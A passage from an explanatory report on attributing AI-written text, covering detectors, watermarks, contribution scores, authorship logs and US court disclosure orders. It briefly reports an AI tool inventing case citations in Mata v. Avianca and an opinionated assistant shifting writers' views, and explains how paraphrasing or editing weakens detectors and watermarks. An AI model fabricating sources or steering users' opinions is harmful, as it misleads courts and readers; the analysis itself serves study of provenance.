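Zhao and colleagues then added versions paraphrased by a separate program. Accuracy on the news articles fell to 77%, and to 67% when the test also included texts paraphrased twice. Training on paraphrased examples brought it back to 95% and 93%. Some of the improvement carried over to paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which the detector had not been trained on. The retrained version was 87% accurate on that test, compared with 62% for the original.

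Some of the fall comes from how Zhao and colleagues labeled the paraphrased documents. They kept each one in its original class because they held that involvement depends on how the text was first produced. A human article with light AI edits stayed in the "low" class even after another program had reworded it throughout. A detector that classed such an article as heavily machine-written would be marked wrong, although many readers would class it the same way. Tripto and colleagues' two answer keys, described in the previous section, had the same effect.

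The four classes would also fit the leakage report poorly. Its introduction belongs in the second class and much of the rest in the fourth, except for what the analyst rewrote. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their data doesn't cover text that people and models revise in turn over several rounds.

### False alarms

Missing a machine-written passage usually does little harm, but wrongly telling an employer or a university that a machine wrote someone's work can seriously harm that person. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) points out that authorship is harder to prove than to dispute. When a detector is used to accuse people, its average accuracy therefore matters less than how many machine texts it catches while almost never flagging a human one.

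Detectors differ widely on that test. Kirichenko cites an audit by Jabarian and Imas (2025) of four detectors on 1,992 passages, in which openly available systems mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text. When the auditors allowed at most one false alarm in 200 human passages, only one commercial system could still detect machine writing. Kirichenko also cites Tufts and colleagues (2025), who allowed one false alarm in 100 and found that some detectors detected no machine text on unfamiliar subjects and models.

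Marking individual spans makes it more likely that a document will be wrongly flagged somewhere, because the detector can be wrong about each span. If a detector wrongly flags just 1% of human sentences, and its mistakes are independent, someone who writes a 100-sentence report alone has a 63% chance of having at least one sentence marked as machine-written.

Kirichenko's study gives a reason to expect detectors to make mistakes about ordinary professional writing. A strict brief, a house style or a template narrows a writer's choices, and may make a person's text look more like what detectors associate with machines. Kirichenko tested the effect of such conditions on Russian texts from four families of models, comparing pairs in which the same model did the same task from differently worded instructions. A measure of origin alone should not have changed within a pair, because both texts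 came from the same model. All four of the study's measures of machine-likeness changed, three falling and one rising.

In another check, changing how the software processed formatting marks turned a confident "machine" verdict into "human", even though every character of the full text stayed the same. Kirichenko also found that a document's source alone was enough to separate the human texts from the machine ones perfectly. A detector trained on such a collection could score very well by learning to recognise the sources. Su and colleagues' texts are less open to this problem because the human and machine passages appear in the same document.

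A report to a water company's board has a set structure and stock phrases, so if a detector flags the analyst's recommendations, the secretary can't tell whether it did so because the model polished them or because recommendations to boards all sound alike.

### Could a watermark do better?

Watermarks, such as the machine-readable marks that the European Commission requires, avoid some of these problems because nobody has to guess from style.

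One well-known type of watermark biases word choice. Before the model picks each word, its software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half, then makes words from one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured words, which should make up about half of any ordinary text and noticeably more of a watermarked one.

Editing would weaken a mark like this without necessarily erasing it. In a 200-word passage, chance would give about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 7. A passage with 150 is about seven standard deviations above that, which leaves no real doubt that it carries the mark. If someone then replaces half of the words, with no preference for favoured ones, about 75 of the original favoured words remain and the replacements add about 50. The total of 125 is 3.5 standard deviations above chance,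 which is still fairly strong evidence. In versions where the set of favoured words depends on the preceding word, the signal would fade faster, because changing one word also spoils the check on the next.

This kind of watermark is hard to detect in a short span, even before anyone edits it. The lawyer's sentence about filing errors had 12 words. If nine of them were favoured, the same proportion as in the long passage, that would be weak evidence of a watermark, because about 7% of unmarked 12-word sentences would have at least nine favoured words by chance. The watermark could plausibly show that a model wrote much of a document without showing which sentences it wrote.

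These figures illustrate the mechanism, but an actual provider's watermark could survive ordinary editing better or worse. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) note in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that researchers have proved limits on how strong a watermark can be, while others have designed watermarks that nobody can detect without the key.

Even a mark that survived perfectly would show only which wording came from a model. The mark is added as the model produces words, so it behaves roughly like a last-rewrite rule. When the model tightened the prose of the whole leakage report, it would have put some of its mark into the introduction that the analyst wrote herself. If she had read an argument in a chat window and typed it out in her own words, the mark would have been lost.

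### Scoring the person's share

The secretary may not need to find spans. A contribution score gives one number for how much of the text comes from the person, without locating the spans. Xie and colleagues (2026) proposed a score based on surprisal, and Amin and colleagues describe and test it.

The idea is that the easier the finished text is to predict from what a person typed, the more of its content that person supplied, and that the model supplied whatever remains hard to predict.

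To turn this into a number, call the person's input *x* and the finished text *y*, made up of words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. A language model gives the whole text a probability by multiplying together its probabilities for each word, given the words before it. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the surprisal of the text is the total surprisal of its words:

I(*y*) = −log P(*y*₁) − log P(*y*₂ | *y*₁) − log P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂) − …

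Next, the model reads the person's input first and we add up the surprisals again. Call this second total I(*y* | *x*). The difference between the two totals is the amount of surprise that the input removed, and dividing by the first total makes it a share:

score = [I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*)] / I(*y*) = 1 − I(*y* | *x*) / I(*y*)

Suppose a model assigns a text 100 nats of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it. The score is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6. If the person had pasted a nearly finished draft into the prompt, the second total would be close to zero and the score close to 1. An irrelevant prompt would barely change the total, so the score would be about 0, and a misleading prompt could make the score negative.

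When the prompt is unavailable, Xie and colleagues estimate the minimum a person must have contributed. They replace the second total with a fixed allowance for each word, so the estimate is 1 minus the allowance divided by the text's average surprisal per word. With an allowance of 0.5 nats, a text that averages 1 nat per word scores 0.5, and one that averages 2 nats scores 0.75. More unusual wording raises the estimate, whether it came from a person or a machine.

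Xie and colleagues originally tested the main score on articles for which the person had supplied a full draft to polish, a summary, a title or only a subject. The score fell in that order, as it should. It also matched 96% of people's judgments about which of two cases involved more human contribution, and it needs no training data. Xie and colleagues warned, however, that supplying information isn't the same as creativity or authorship.

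### The same text scores 0.17 and 0.68

Amin and colleagues think those tests couldn't have revealed the score's main weakness. Someone who supplies a full draft gives the model more of the article's substance than someone who supplies a title, and also more of its exact words. Because substance and exact words increase together at every step, a score that measured only how many words the model could copy would pass the same tests as a score that measured contribution.

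To separate the two, they held the text fixed and changed what the evaluating model could see. They attached a line of unrelated random identifiers, such as codes and invented measurements, to each of 300 machine-written news articles. They then scored each text with three different evaluator contexts: one containing the matching identifiers, one containing none, and one containing different identifiers of the same type. Any change in a text's score therefore had to come from the context.

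With Llama-3.1-8B as the evaluator, the average score was 0.17 without the identifiers and 0.68 with them. The two scores lead to opposite conclusions about whether a machine or a person wrote most of the text. Wrong identifiers produced about half of the increase by making the line's layout predictable, and the rest came from exact matches.

Amin and colleagues repeated the test with six other models, the largest with 753 billion parameters. Showing the matching identifiers raised the score in all 2,100 combinations of model and article, by an average of 32 to 51 points out of 100, depending on the model. Scientific abstracts gave similar results.

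Random codes are artificial, but two people can easily hold different records of the same prompt. The company that runs a model may log everything the model received, including hidden instructions and documents added by software, while an employer sees only what the employee typed. Amin and colleagues also scored articles with such identifiers woven in, and for one model the average was 0.85 with the full prompt on record and 0.15 with only the visible request. The company could conclude that the employee did most of the work, while the employer could conclude that the employee did hardly any.

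Amin and colleagues object that the score gives the most credit for strings that a model couldn't have predicted but can easily reproduce, such as these identifiers, even if they are irrelevant to the article. They accept that the person supplied the identifiers, which may be a reason to give the person credit for them. They also concede that what matters depends on the task, since an identifier that is meaningless in a news story might be essential to a laboratory protocol.

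That concession limits the result, and so does a pilot test in which changes to ordinary vocabulary had little or no effect. The problem mostly affects strings that a model could hardly guess, but real documents contain plenty of those, including names, quotations, reference numbers and figures. If the analyst had pasted a list of pipe numbers into her prompt and the model had copied them into a table, her score would have gone up, even if the list came straight from a database.

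### Why a few strings can outweigh an argument

Amin and colleagues explain the result with a "credit ledger," which shows exactly how much each part of a text adds to the score. It takes only a few lines to derive.

Divide the text into any spans you like. For span *k*, let *S*ₖ be its surprisal without the prompt and *T*ₖ its surprisal with the prompt, in both cases given the text before it. These add up to the two totals from earlier, so the score is the sum of all the differences *S*ₖ − *T*ₖ, divided by I(*y*). We can write each span's part of that sum as a product:

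(*S*ₖ − *T*ₖ) / I(*y*) = [*S*ₖ / I(*y*)] × [1 − *T*ₖ / *S*ₖ]

The first factor is the span's share of the text's total surprisal. The second is the score the span would get by itself. The overall score is therefore an average of the spans' scores, weighted by their shares of surprisal.

In Amin and colleagues' worked example, an article contains 400 nats of information and scores 0.40. A line of identifiers adds another 100 nats. That line scores 0.95 because the prompt makes it almost completely predictable.

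| Part of the text | Nats without the prompt | Nats with the prompt | Own score | Weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 400 | 240 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Identifiers | 100 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Whole text | 500 | 245 | | 1.0 | 0.51 |

The score rises from 0.40 to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, although nobody has contributed anything to the article itself.

The formula doesn't measure meaning. Each fragment of a random code carries several nats, while a fragment of fluent machine prose carries about one, so a short code can count as much as a much longer sentence. In practice, the formula may more often give too little weight to important changes. When the lawyer added "not" to her memo, she reversed its claim. If the model had given that word a probability of one in seven, it would have carried about 2 nats, and in a memo with 500 nats her correction could move the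 score by at most 0.4 of a percentage point.

Amin and colleagues advise against ignoring codes and numbers when computing the score, because that would also remove real contributions such as measurements, and names and quotations would still cause the same problem. They suggest publishing the ledger along with the score, so that a reader can see whether most of the credit comes from the argument or from a list of part numbers. This would make the score a kind of span-level disclosure, with an amount attached to each span, but the reader would still have to decide which spans mattered.

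### What the prompt and the text leave out

A better score could perhaps give less weight to copied strings. It would still have to assume that the person wrote the prompt.

Suppose two analysts submit the same outline to the same model and get the same leakage report. The first worked out the outline herself, while the second pasted it in from another chatbot. Someone who sees only the outline and the report can't tell the two cases apart. Say the first analyst's true contribution is 0.8 and the second's is 0, by whatever definition we have chosen.

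Any method has to give both analysts the same number. An answer of 0.8 is exactly right for the first analyst but off by 0.8 for the second. Answering 0.4 makes the worst-case error as small as possible, but it is still off by 0.4 for both.

Amin and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose the same prompt and text could have come from a history in which the person contributed *c* or from one in which the person contributed nothing. For any estimate *f*, the distances from *f* to *c* and from *f* to 0 add up to at least *c*, so any method that sees only the prompt and the text must be off by at least *c*/2 in one of the two cases. Adding randomness doesn't help, and neither does a more capable model, which can learn what usually happens but not what happened this time. The possible error also grows with the size of the apparent contribution.

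This statement concerns the worst case and doesn't show that such methods are usually wrong. Suppose 95 of every 100 analysts write their own outlines and contribute 0.8, and the other five paste them in. A program that always answers 0.8 has an average error of only 0.04. That could be accurate enough for a company that wants to know how its staff use AI overall. But the program can't identify the five, and it would credit each of them with work they hadn't done.

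The bound doesn't rule out detecting machine text in general either, because a program can learn to tell human and machine writing apart where they differ reliably. Su and colleagues' best detector also estimated the machine-written share of each document, with an average error of less than two percentage points. This is consistent with the bound, because all of their documents came from one known procedure and the detector had trained on thousands of others made in the same way. The secretary doesn't know what procedure produced the leakage report, so a detector's estimate for it may be badly wrong even if its estimates are accurate on average across a collection of texts.

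The bound applies only while both histories remain possible. A process record, or other evidence that the analyst typed and revised the outline herself, could rule one out. Amin and colleagues recommend such evidence for any claim about a particular document, but note that it doesn't by itself settle how much anyone's contribution was worth.

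## Can writers, or the software they write in, keep a reliable record?

The analyst was present for every step of the leakage report, so the simplest record of who wrote what is her own memory. Most disclosure forms rely on memory too, because authors usually fill them in after finishing the work.

### What writers remember a week later

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested such memories with 184 people. For each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, participants produced five ideas, each a few keywords long, and then a sentence about each idea. They alternated between working alone and using a chatbot, both for the ideas and for the sentences. When they worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. When they used the chatbot, they could only paste its text and delete parts of it, so the researchers knew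 where each participant's 40 ideas and 40 sentences had come from.

About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether they had used AI for the idea and for the wording. They were right about 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

Accuracy depended heavily on the combination. The table shows estimates from a statistical model. The estimates for sentences are higher than the raw 72.8%, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the values themselves.

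| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people wrote up an idea from the chatbot themselves, they did worse than chance at naming its source, usually remembering the idea as their own. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

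People made mistakes in both directions. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that when people had forgotten a source, they guessed "AI" for 43% of ideas but 60% of sentences. A disclosure written from memory would therefore tend to credit the writer with too many of the model's ideas and the model with some of the writer's wording. More than half of the participants said that style, such as tone, grammar or length, sometimes helped them decide, so they were partly inferring the source from the text itself, as an AI detector does.

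Forty short items that alternate between sources are easy to confuse, and few participants guessed that the second session would be about memory. The analyst worked on a single report and will surely remember that a model drafted it. In other ways her sources are harder to remember, because each of her sentences has two or more, while each sentence in the experiment had only one, and the secretary might not ask until months later. The experiment gives good reason to distrust a writer's memory of where individual spans and ideas came from, but much less reason to distrust her memory that a model wrote the first draft. A writer who knows she will have to fill in a disclosure form can also take notes.

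### What writers choose to declare

People who know that a model wrote a text may still not disclose it. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, had 30 people produce postcards from New York and upload them to a blog. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. GPT-3 supplied the others, which they edited, picked from three versions or accepted as written. They mostly felt that the AI's postcards belonged to the AI, but for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the upload form's empty author field.

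In a second study with 96 people, the form had a menu of possible authors that included "AI". For a postcard they had simply accepted, 71 chose an AI label, whereas seven of 30 people in the first study named the AI for the same kind of postcard. The menu probably explains much of the difference, though the second study also had participants upload a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter, which may have made them think harder about credit.

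Even with the menu, 25 of the 96 didn't mention AI. Some participants compared the AI to Word or Google Docs, which nobody credits, and one in the first study worried that people would take offence at an AI-written message. Postcards are low-stakes, and both studies date from 2022, before most people had habits or rules for crediting AI. The results still suggest that a form should ask about AI directly, and that some people won't answer fully even then.

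### Influence on words that people typed themselves

An honest writer who remembers where every word came from could still miss part of the model's contribution, because the model can also influence the writer's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in people's posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

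In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people about their sessions with such an assistant and analysing logs of 1,291 sessions on the same subject. The assistant offered text whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. The median writer accepted 28 words of a 112-word essay, so a span-level disclosure would mark a quarter of it as AI-written.

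The assistant also seems to have affected the other three quarters. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that people typed something about it themselves by 1.65. For example, if 20% of writers would otherwise have typed something about loneliness, seeing a suggestion about it would raise that to about 29%. Some of this link may instead reflect the writers' influence on the assistant, because it based its suggestions on what they had already typed. But writers with a favourable assistant also discussed different topics from writers with a critical one, which is hard to explain unless the suggestions influenced what they wrote.

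The interviews support this. One participant said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. Another disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and argued against it, so even rejected suggestions affected what the essay was about. Participants still felt in full control because they could always change the text.

No label on the finished essay could show this influence, since the writers chose and typed the words. Logs from the software in these experiments can show some of it, because they recorded every suggestion that appeared on screen and whether the writer accepted, edited or ignored it.

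### How writing software assigns text

A process record doesn't rely on the writer's memory, but some of the events in it are better evidence than others.

| Event | What the log can contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The writer types | Each key and its time | Whether she composed the words or copied them from another screen |
| A built-in model adds text | The request, the reply and whether she kept it | Whether she read it before keeping it |
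| The writer pastes | The text, the time and sometimes the source | Who wrote it, if the log has no record of the source |
| The writer edits labelled text | The wording before and after | Whether the edit changed the claim |

Research software can log nearly everything. Bhat and colleagues recorded keystroke timing, cursor movements and suggestions, then replayed each session for its writer. CoAuthor, the research system that produced the GPT-3 essays on which Zeng and colleagues tested detectors, also logged its sessions. Draxler and colleagues report that CoAuthor's developers introduced measures of how equally the person and the model had contributed text.

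Commercial programs have to turn such events into labels that a writer can use. In the text editor iA Writer, the writer makes many of the decisions, as a support page, iA's *Authorship*, explains. The process goes roughly like this:

1. With the feature on, the app attributes whatever the writer types to her.
2. When she pastes something, she can choose whether to paste it as AI text, as a named person's or as reference material. She can also select existing text and assign it to an author.
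3. The app applies some labels with less help. It marks changes that Apple's built-in AI makes to the text, according to iA's *How to Stay in Control of Apple's AI Writing Tools*. It can also recognise a pasted ChatGPT conversation and offer to save its authorship.
4. When the writer changes a word of AI text, that word loses its AI label, as Matthew Cassinelli's *iA Writer helps you become a better Ai writer with Authorship* describes.
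5. The app stores the labels in a block at the end of the file, as a list of positions in the text.

A sample of that block in *Markdown Annotations*, a forum post about the format, shows how finely authorship can be divided in edited text. The sample text is 95 characters long, about one sentence, and is split into eight alternating stretches, with 34 characters from the human and 61 from the AI. Two of the human's four stretches are only four characters long. iA tried putting the labels directly into the text but found that they got in the way, because every other word can have a different author.

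Removing the AI label from each changed word applies a last-rewrite rule word by word. If the analyst reworded every sentence of the model's argument about leakage, the AI labels would gradually disappear while the argument stayed. iA seems happy with that. Its post about the feature's colours encourages writers to treat improving the marked text until it is their own as a game. The labels suit that purpose well because they show a writer which passages she hasn't yet worked on.

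The labels are weaker evidence for anyone other than the writer. A writer can transfer text from one author to another, or remove all the authorship data from the file. The labels also depend on everyone using the same app. If a colleague opens the file in another program and adds ten characters at the beginning, every later label will sit ten characters too early. iA Writer detects the mismatch and warns the writer, who can then paste in the outside edits and attribute them to an author she chooses. But if the colleague had also used a chatbot, the colleague's text and the chatbot's would both be attributed to that one author.

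iA Writer removes the labels when exporting a document as a PDF, a web page or a Word file, and keeps them only when someone shares the original file. The board of the water company would presumably get a PDF, so the secretary would see none of the labels even if the analyst had labelled every word correctly.

*HaLLMark*, a research tool, records a writer's exchanges with a language model on a timeline, separate from the text itself. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) presents it as a way for writers to follow publishers' policies and explain their use of AI. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) describes the timeline as using grey blocks for the person's writing, purple for prompts and blue for AI text that the writer used. If the writer later rewrites a blue passage, the timeline still shows that it started from the model's version.

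The 13 creative writers who tried *HaLLMark* said it helped them keep a sense of control and ownership, and thought it would help them be open with others about using AI. That is encouraging, but the study did not test whether publishers would believe a timeline.

Grammarly Authorship is meant for that situation. According to the company's guide for instructors, students can turn on tracking in Microsoft Word and Google Docs, then submit a report on where their text came from, including sources on the web and on their own computers. The guide presents the report as a more objective basis for academic integrity cases. The report is better than a detector's guess about style because it draws on events during the writing. It can also help a student under suspicion show hours of drafting and revision, which a detector can't do.

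### Labels that travel with a published text

Even a good record is little use to readers if it stays in the writing program. Weekly designed the proposed HTML attribute, `ai-disclosure`, for authors to use when they publish a text on the web. An HTML page consists of nested elements, such as headings, paragraphs and sidebars, and each could have its own label. The four possible values are `none`, `ai-assisted`, `ai-generated` and `autonomous`.

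Weekly's announcement to a web standards group contrasts this with coarser methods, which could not label parts of a page separately. One is a label for the whole page. Another, proposed in a draft published through the IETF (2025), which develops many internet standards, would have the server send the disclosure along with the page. That version of the draft was due to expire in November 2025.

The attribute suits contributions that sit side by side. It could label single words, because HTML lets authors wrap any stretch of text in an element, but iA's 95-character sample would need eight elements. The label also applies to the element rather than the words inside it, so if an editor later asks a model to rewrite a paragraph labelled `none`, the label stays until somebody changes it.

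An author can set the attribute to the wrong value. Weekly calls the attribute a voluntary declaration and intends it to complement C2PA, an industry coalition's specification for provenance records that software can check cryptographically. Under C2PA, a program records what it did to a file, signs the record and attaches it to the file. The record includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the content, so anyone can tell whether the content has changed since it was signed.

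This works better for a finished photograph than for a document that people are still editing, because changing even one comma changes the text's hash. The next program can sign a new record that refers to the old one, but a program that doesn't support C2PA will break the chain of records. Copying a paragraph from a signed report into an email also generally leaves the record behind.

A signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was accurate when it was signed. If the analyst pasted a chatbot's paragraph, labelled it as her own and had her software sign the result, the signature would be valid even though the label was false.

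### Line-by-line labels in software code

Programmers have gone furthest with span-level records, partly because their tools already divide text into lines and keep every version. But those tools lack information about AI. *Agent Blame* (Varadarajan, 2026) points out that git blame shows who committed a line, but not whether that person wrote it or accepted it from an AI agent.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from a company that makes an AI coding tool, proposes a common format for the missing information. Each record names a version of the code and lists ranges of lines, such as lines 10 to 25 of a certain file. For each range, it can give the model, a link to the conversation that produced the code and one of four labels: human, AI, mixed or unknown. To find the origin of a line, a programmer would:

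1. use git blame, or an equivalent, to find the version that last changed the line;
2. open the record for that version;
3. find the range that contains the line.

The lookup starts with git blame, so it attributes each line to the last version that changed it. Suppose an agent writes lines 10 to 25, and a programmer then corrects line 12. Git blame now points to the programmer's version for line 12 and to the agent's version for the other 15 lines, which seems reasonable. If a formatting program then re-indents the whole block, git blame points to the formatting change for all 16 lines. The agent's record still exists, but the lookup no longer finds it unless the programmer tells git blame to skip the formatting change or a tool has copied the labels forward.

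Cursor's draft lets a record include a hash of each range of code, so software can recognise the code if someone moves it to another file. But the hash covers the range's exact content, so it will not match if someone moves only half of the range or renames one variable in it.

Rebasing, which programmers use to tidy a project's history, is harder to handle. Git gives the rewritten versions new identifiers, so a record that refers to an old identifier no longer points to anything in the current history. The draft leaves this problem to the people who build tools with it, and they are expected to try different solutions.

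The draft's label "mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. The PAN competition put the equivalent kinds of prose in separate categories, and a reviewer would probably want to know which kind she was reading. So even in the field with the most detailed records, the label for overlapping contributions doesn't show whether the person or the AI wrote the original.

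The link to the conversation makes up for much of this. A programmer who finds a strange line can read what someone asked the agent to do, which is usually more helpful than learning that an AI wrote it. Git AI, a tool for recording AI authorship in code, suggests tracing every failure in a live system back to the session that produced the faulty line, then adding safeguards where that makes sense. Varadarajan hopes that labels will also help reviewers tell whether someone designed code deliberately or accepted it without scrutiny. That seems too hopeful, because a label showing who wrote the code doesn't show how closely anyone checked it.

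These formats are also new. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) placed Cursor's format in the consultancy's "Assess" category in April and reported early interest from teams that want better traceability.

Prose would be harder to track than code. A line of code usually holds one short statement, but many text files store a whole paragraph as one line, so changing a word would make the entire paragraph count as mixed text.

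### Text that comes from outside the record

A log covers only what happens in the software that keeps it, and a writer can easily use AI elsewhere. The log would record only human typing for the lawyer who read a chatbot's argument about filing errors and typed it into her memo in her own words, or for someone who retyped a chatbot's paragraph from a phone.

Keystroke times might identify the second person. People who are composing usually stop, go back and change their minds, whereas someone copying may type steadily from beginning to end. But a person who drafts by hand and types up the result would produce the same pattern. If a university treated steady typing as proof of cheating, it would falsely accuse some writers, as AI detectors do.

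Even researchers who control the software can't keep a complete record. Zindulka and colleagues blocked pasting and logged each time a participant left the experiment's window, but couldn't record what anyone did elsewhere. They found no suspicious difference between the conditions and concluded that participants had generally followed the instructions. That evidence is enough for averages over 184 people, but not for settling a dispute about what one of them did.

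Ordinary work involves more programs than an experiment does. The analyst might plan her report in a chatbot, write it in Word, have a colleague comment by email and run a grammar checker at the end. Each program may keep its own log with its own attribution rule, and some will keep no log. For code, the company Span tries to solve part of this problem by comparing agents' records with changes to the files in the order they happened. Where no record exists, Cursor's label "unknown" is accurate, and a writing tool that labels such text "human" by default implies more than the evidence supports.

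Logs are better evidence that a model supplied some text than that it didn't. A log records any paragraph inserted by a built-in assistant, but if it shows no insertions, the writer may have worked alone or may have used a model in another window. A long history of false starts and revisions makes it more likely that the writer worked alone, because faking one would take considerable effort, though an AI agent that can operate a keyboard might make this easier.

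The log for the leakage report's recommendations shows forty minutes of typing and then one large paste. If the log keeps the text as well as the times, the secretary can compare the typed and pasted versions to check whether the model replaced the analyst's work, as the paste alone suggests. The analyst may have typed all five recommendations and used the model only to shorten the sentences, or she may have typed three and pasted in a version with five. The secretary can't tell which happened from the finished text, so the log can remove some of the uncertainty behind Amin and colleagues' bound.

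The record can't show whether the two new recommendations were good, whether she thought about them before keeping them, or how much credit she deserves. Someone who knows about leakage has to judge the recommendations, and the secretary would have to ask her whether she thought about them.

### Who keeps the record?

A log detailed enough to answer these questions would also show the board how an employee works, whereas a disclosure describes only the document. The log can contain sentences she deleted because they were foolish or unkind, confidential figures she put into a prompt, and the hours when she was typing.

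Existing tools handle privacy differently. iA Writer processes everything on the writer's own device. Git AI keeps conversations on the programmer's computer when one person uses it. Its team version sends them to a shared store with access controls and filters for secrets and personal information, and provides dashboards that measure how much AI the team uses. Span lets only the author of a trace see its prompts and details, but people with the right permission can see summaries and scores for individual employees, which lets a manager compare them.

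Consent may not mean much when one side has power over the other. Students can choose whether to turn on Grammarly's tracking, but leaving it off becomes risky if an instructor checks essays without a report more closely. The writers who liked *HaLLMark* were viewing their own histories, and they might have felt less in control if an employer could see them too. People who expect someone to read their deleted drafts may also write more cautiously, or do their rough thinking in a program that doesn't keep a log, which would make the record less complete.

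As a reasonable compromise, the writer could keep the full record and disclose only a summary, with the details available if a dispute arises, much as a court might order lawyers to keep records for inspection. But a writer who keeps her own log can alter it. To make changes detectable, each time the analyst saves a draft, her software could send the secretary a hash of the log so far, which reveals nothing about its contents. If the analyst later has to produce the log, the secretary can recalculate the hashes and confirm that it hasn't been changed since. The secretary still wouldn't know what the analyst had done in another window.

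## What have courts required, and have lawyers complied?

Most court rules about AI go back to *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a New York federal court. In 2023 the plaintiff's lawyers, one of whom had used ChatGPT for the research, opposed a motion to dismiss with papers that cited decisions nobody could find. The judge noted that six of the cases seemed to be fake, as did the quotations in them, and ordered the lawyers to explain why they should not be punished.

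Other judges reacted quickly, as Grossman, Grimm and Brown describe in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023). The New York Times reported the story on May 27. Three days later, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on generative AI. A standing order applies to all cases, or a class of cases, before the judge who issues it. Starr's required lawyers to certify either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted. By June 8, three more federal judges had issued orders, and each of the four orders had different requirements.

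Judges can also change their orders at any time. In June 2023, Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required lawyers to disclose which AI tool they had used and how. By August, his order required only the name of the tool.

### Orders that ask for the exact passages

A few judges and one bankruptcy court have required span-level disclosure. The table gives the date of each wording.

| Court or judge | Date | What the filer must identify | What else the filer must certify or disclose |
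|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Stephen Vaden, US Court of International Trade | June 2023 | The "specific portions of text" drafted with a program's assistance | The program, and that its use exposed no confidential information |
| Bankruptcy Court, Western District of Oklahoma | September 2023 | The specific portions of text for which the filer used a program | The program, a check for accuracy, and that no confidential information got out |
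| Judge James Soto, Arizona | September 2023 | Every portion that AI drafted "in whole or in part", by page and line number | The program, and that a person checked the AI's language |
| Judge Evelyn Padin, New Jersey | November 2023 | The portion that generative AI drafted | The program, and that a person reviewed its work |
| Magistrate Judge José Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | May 2025 | "Precisely what portion or portions" contain generated content | The tool, how the filer used it, and that every citation is accurate |

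Two of Vaden's colleagues, Judges Jane Restani and Claire Kelly, adopted almost the same wording in March 2024. Arteaga's order is the most recent in the table. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, quotes the order as an example of American practice in its February 2026 interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*.

The wording matters a great deal when a lawyer and a model have edited the same text. A model drafted the sentence about filing errors, the lawyer reversed it, and a model then polished it. Soto's phrase "in whole or in part" fairly clearly requires the lawyer to cite that sentence's line, because AI drafted at least part of it. Under this any-involvement rule, if she had asked a model to polish all 20 pages of a brief, her notice would presumably have to list every line.

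Padin requires disclosure of the portion that AI drafted, without the words "in part". A lawyer could reasonably think that a sentence stopped being the AI's draft when she reversed its meaning, and that it became the AI's again when the model reworded it. Arteaga requires disclosure of which portions "contain" generated content, so she might list a whole paragraph because it contains one generated sentence, or only the sentence. The word "precisely" suggests listing only the sentence, but of these courts only Soto specifies a unit.

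Vaden's order covers text drafted with a program's assistance "on the basis of natural language prompts", so it seems to exclude a grammar checker that runs by itself. But if a lawyer asks a chatbot to correct her grammar, she has written a prompt and the order seems to apply, even if the chatbot makes the same changes the grammar checker would have made.

The Oklahoma court's wording may be the broadest. A lawyer who reads a chatbot's argument and restates it in her own words has arguably used the program for that text, but she would probably have nothing to mark under Soto's or Padin's order.

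Marked passages may not serve the purposes these judges had in mind. Vaden's court handles trade disputes in which companies submit sensitive business information, and he feared that lawyers would type it into a chatbot whose owner might keep it. That kind of leak happens in the prompt, but the marked passages come from the reply. A lawyer could paste a confidential contract into a chatbot, use none of the answer and have no passage to disclose. The certification that nothing confidential got out addresses the problem much more directly.

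Vaden's court already had a form of span-level marking that works. Its rules require lawyers to bracket confidential business information and to file a second version with the bracketed parts removed. Lawyers can do this consistently because a company's production costs are confidential no matter who typed the sentence or how many people have reworded it. Whether AI "drafted" a sentence, however, depends on who wrote it and how much others have changed it.

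Arteaga's order is meant to ensure accuracy, and it requires filers to certify every citation in the document, whether a person or AI supplied it. If the certificate is true, the list of AI passages adds little information about accuracy, but it would help a law clerk decide what to check first if the certificate might be false.

### Keeping records in case the judge asks

In July 2023, Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California, began requiring lawyers to identify a filing as AI-assisted in its title, in a table before the text or in a separate notice. They must also keep records good enough to identify, if the court asks, the portions that an AI tool created or drafted, but they don't have to list those portions in the filing. Kang suggests keeping every prompt as one way to prove compliance. He exempts spellcheckers, grammar checkers and traditional legal research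 software.

Kang's order requires a lawyer to identify a filing if she drafted its text "with any use of an AI tool", but she may later have to point out only the portions drafted "by" one. She would probably have to identify a brief that she wrote and a model polished, but it might contain no portion that she would have to point out.

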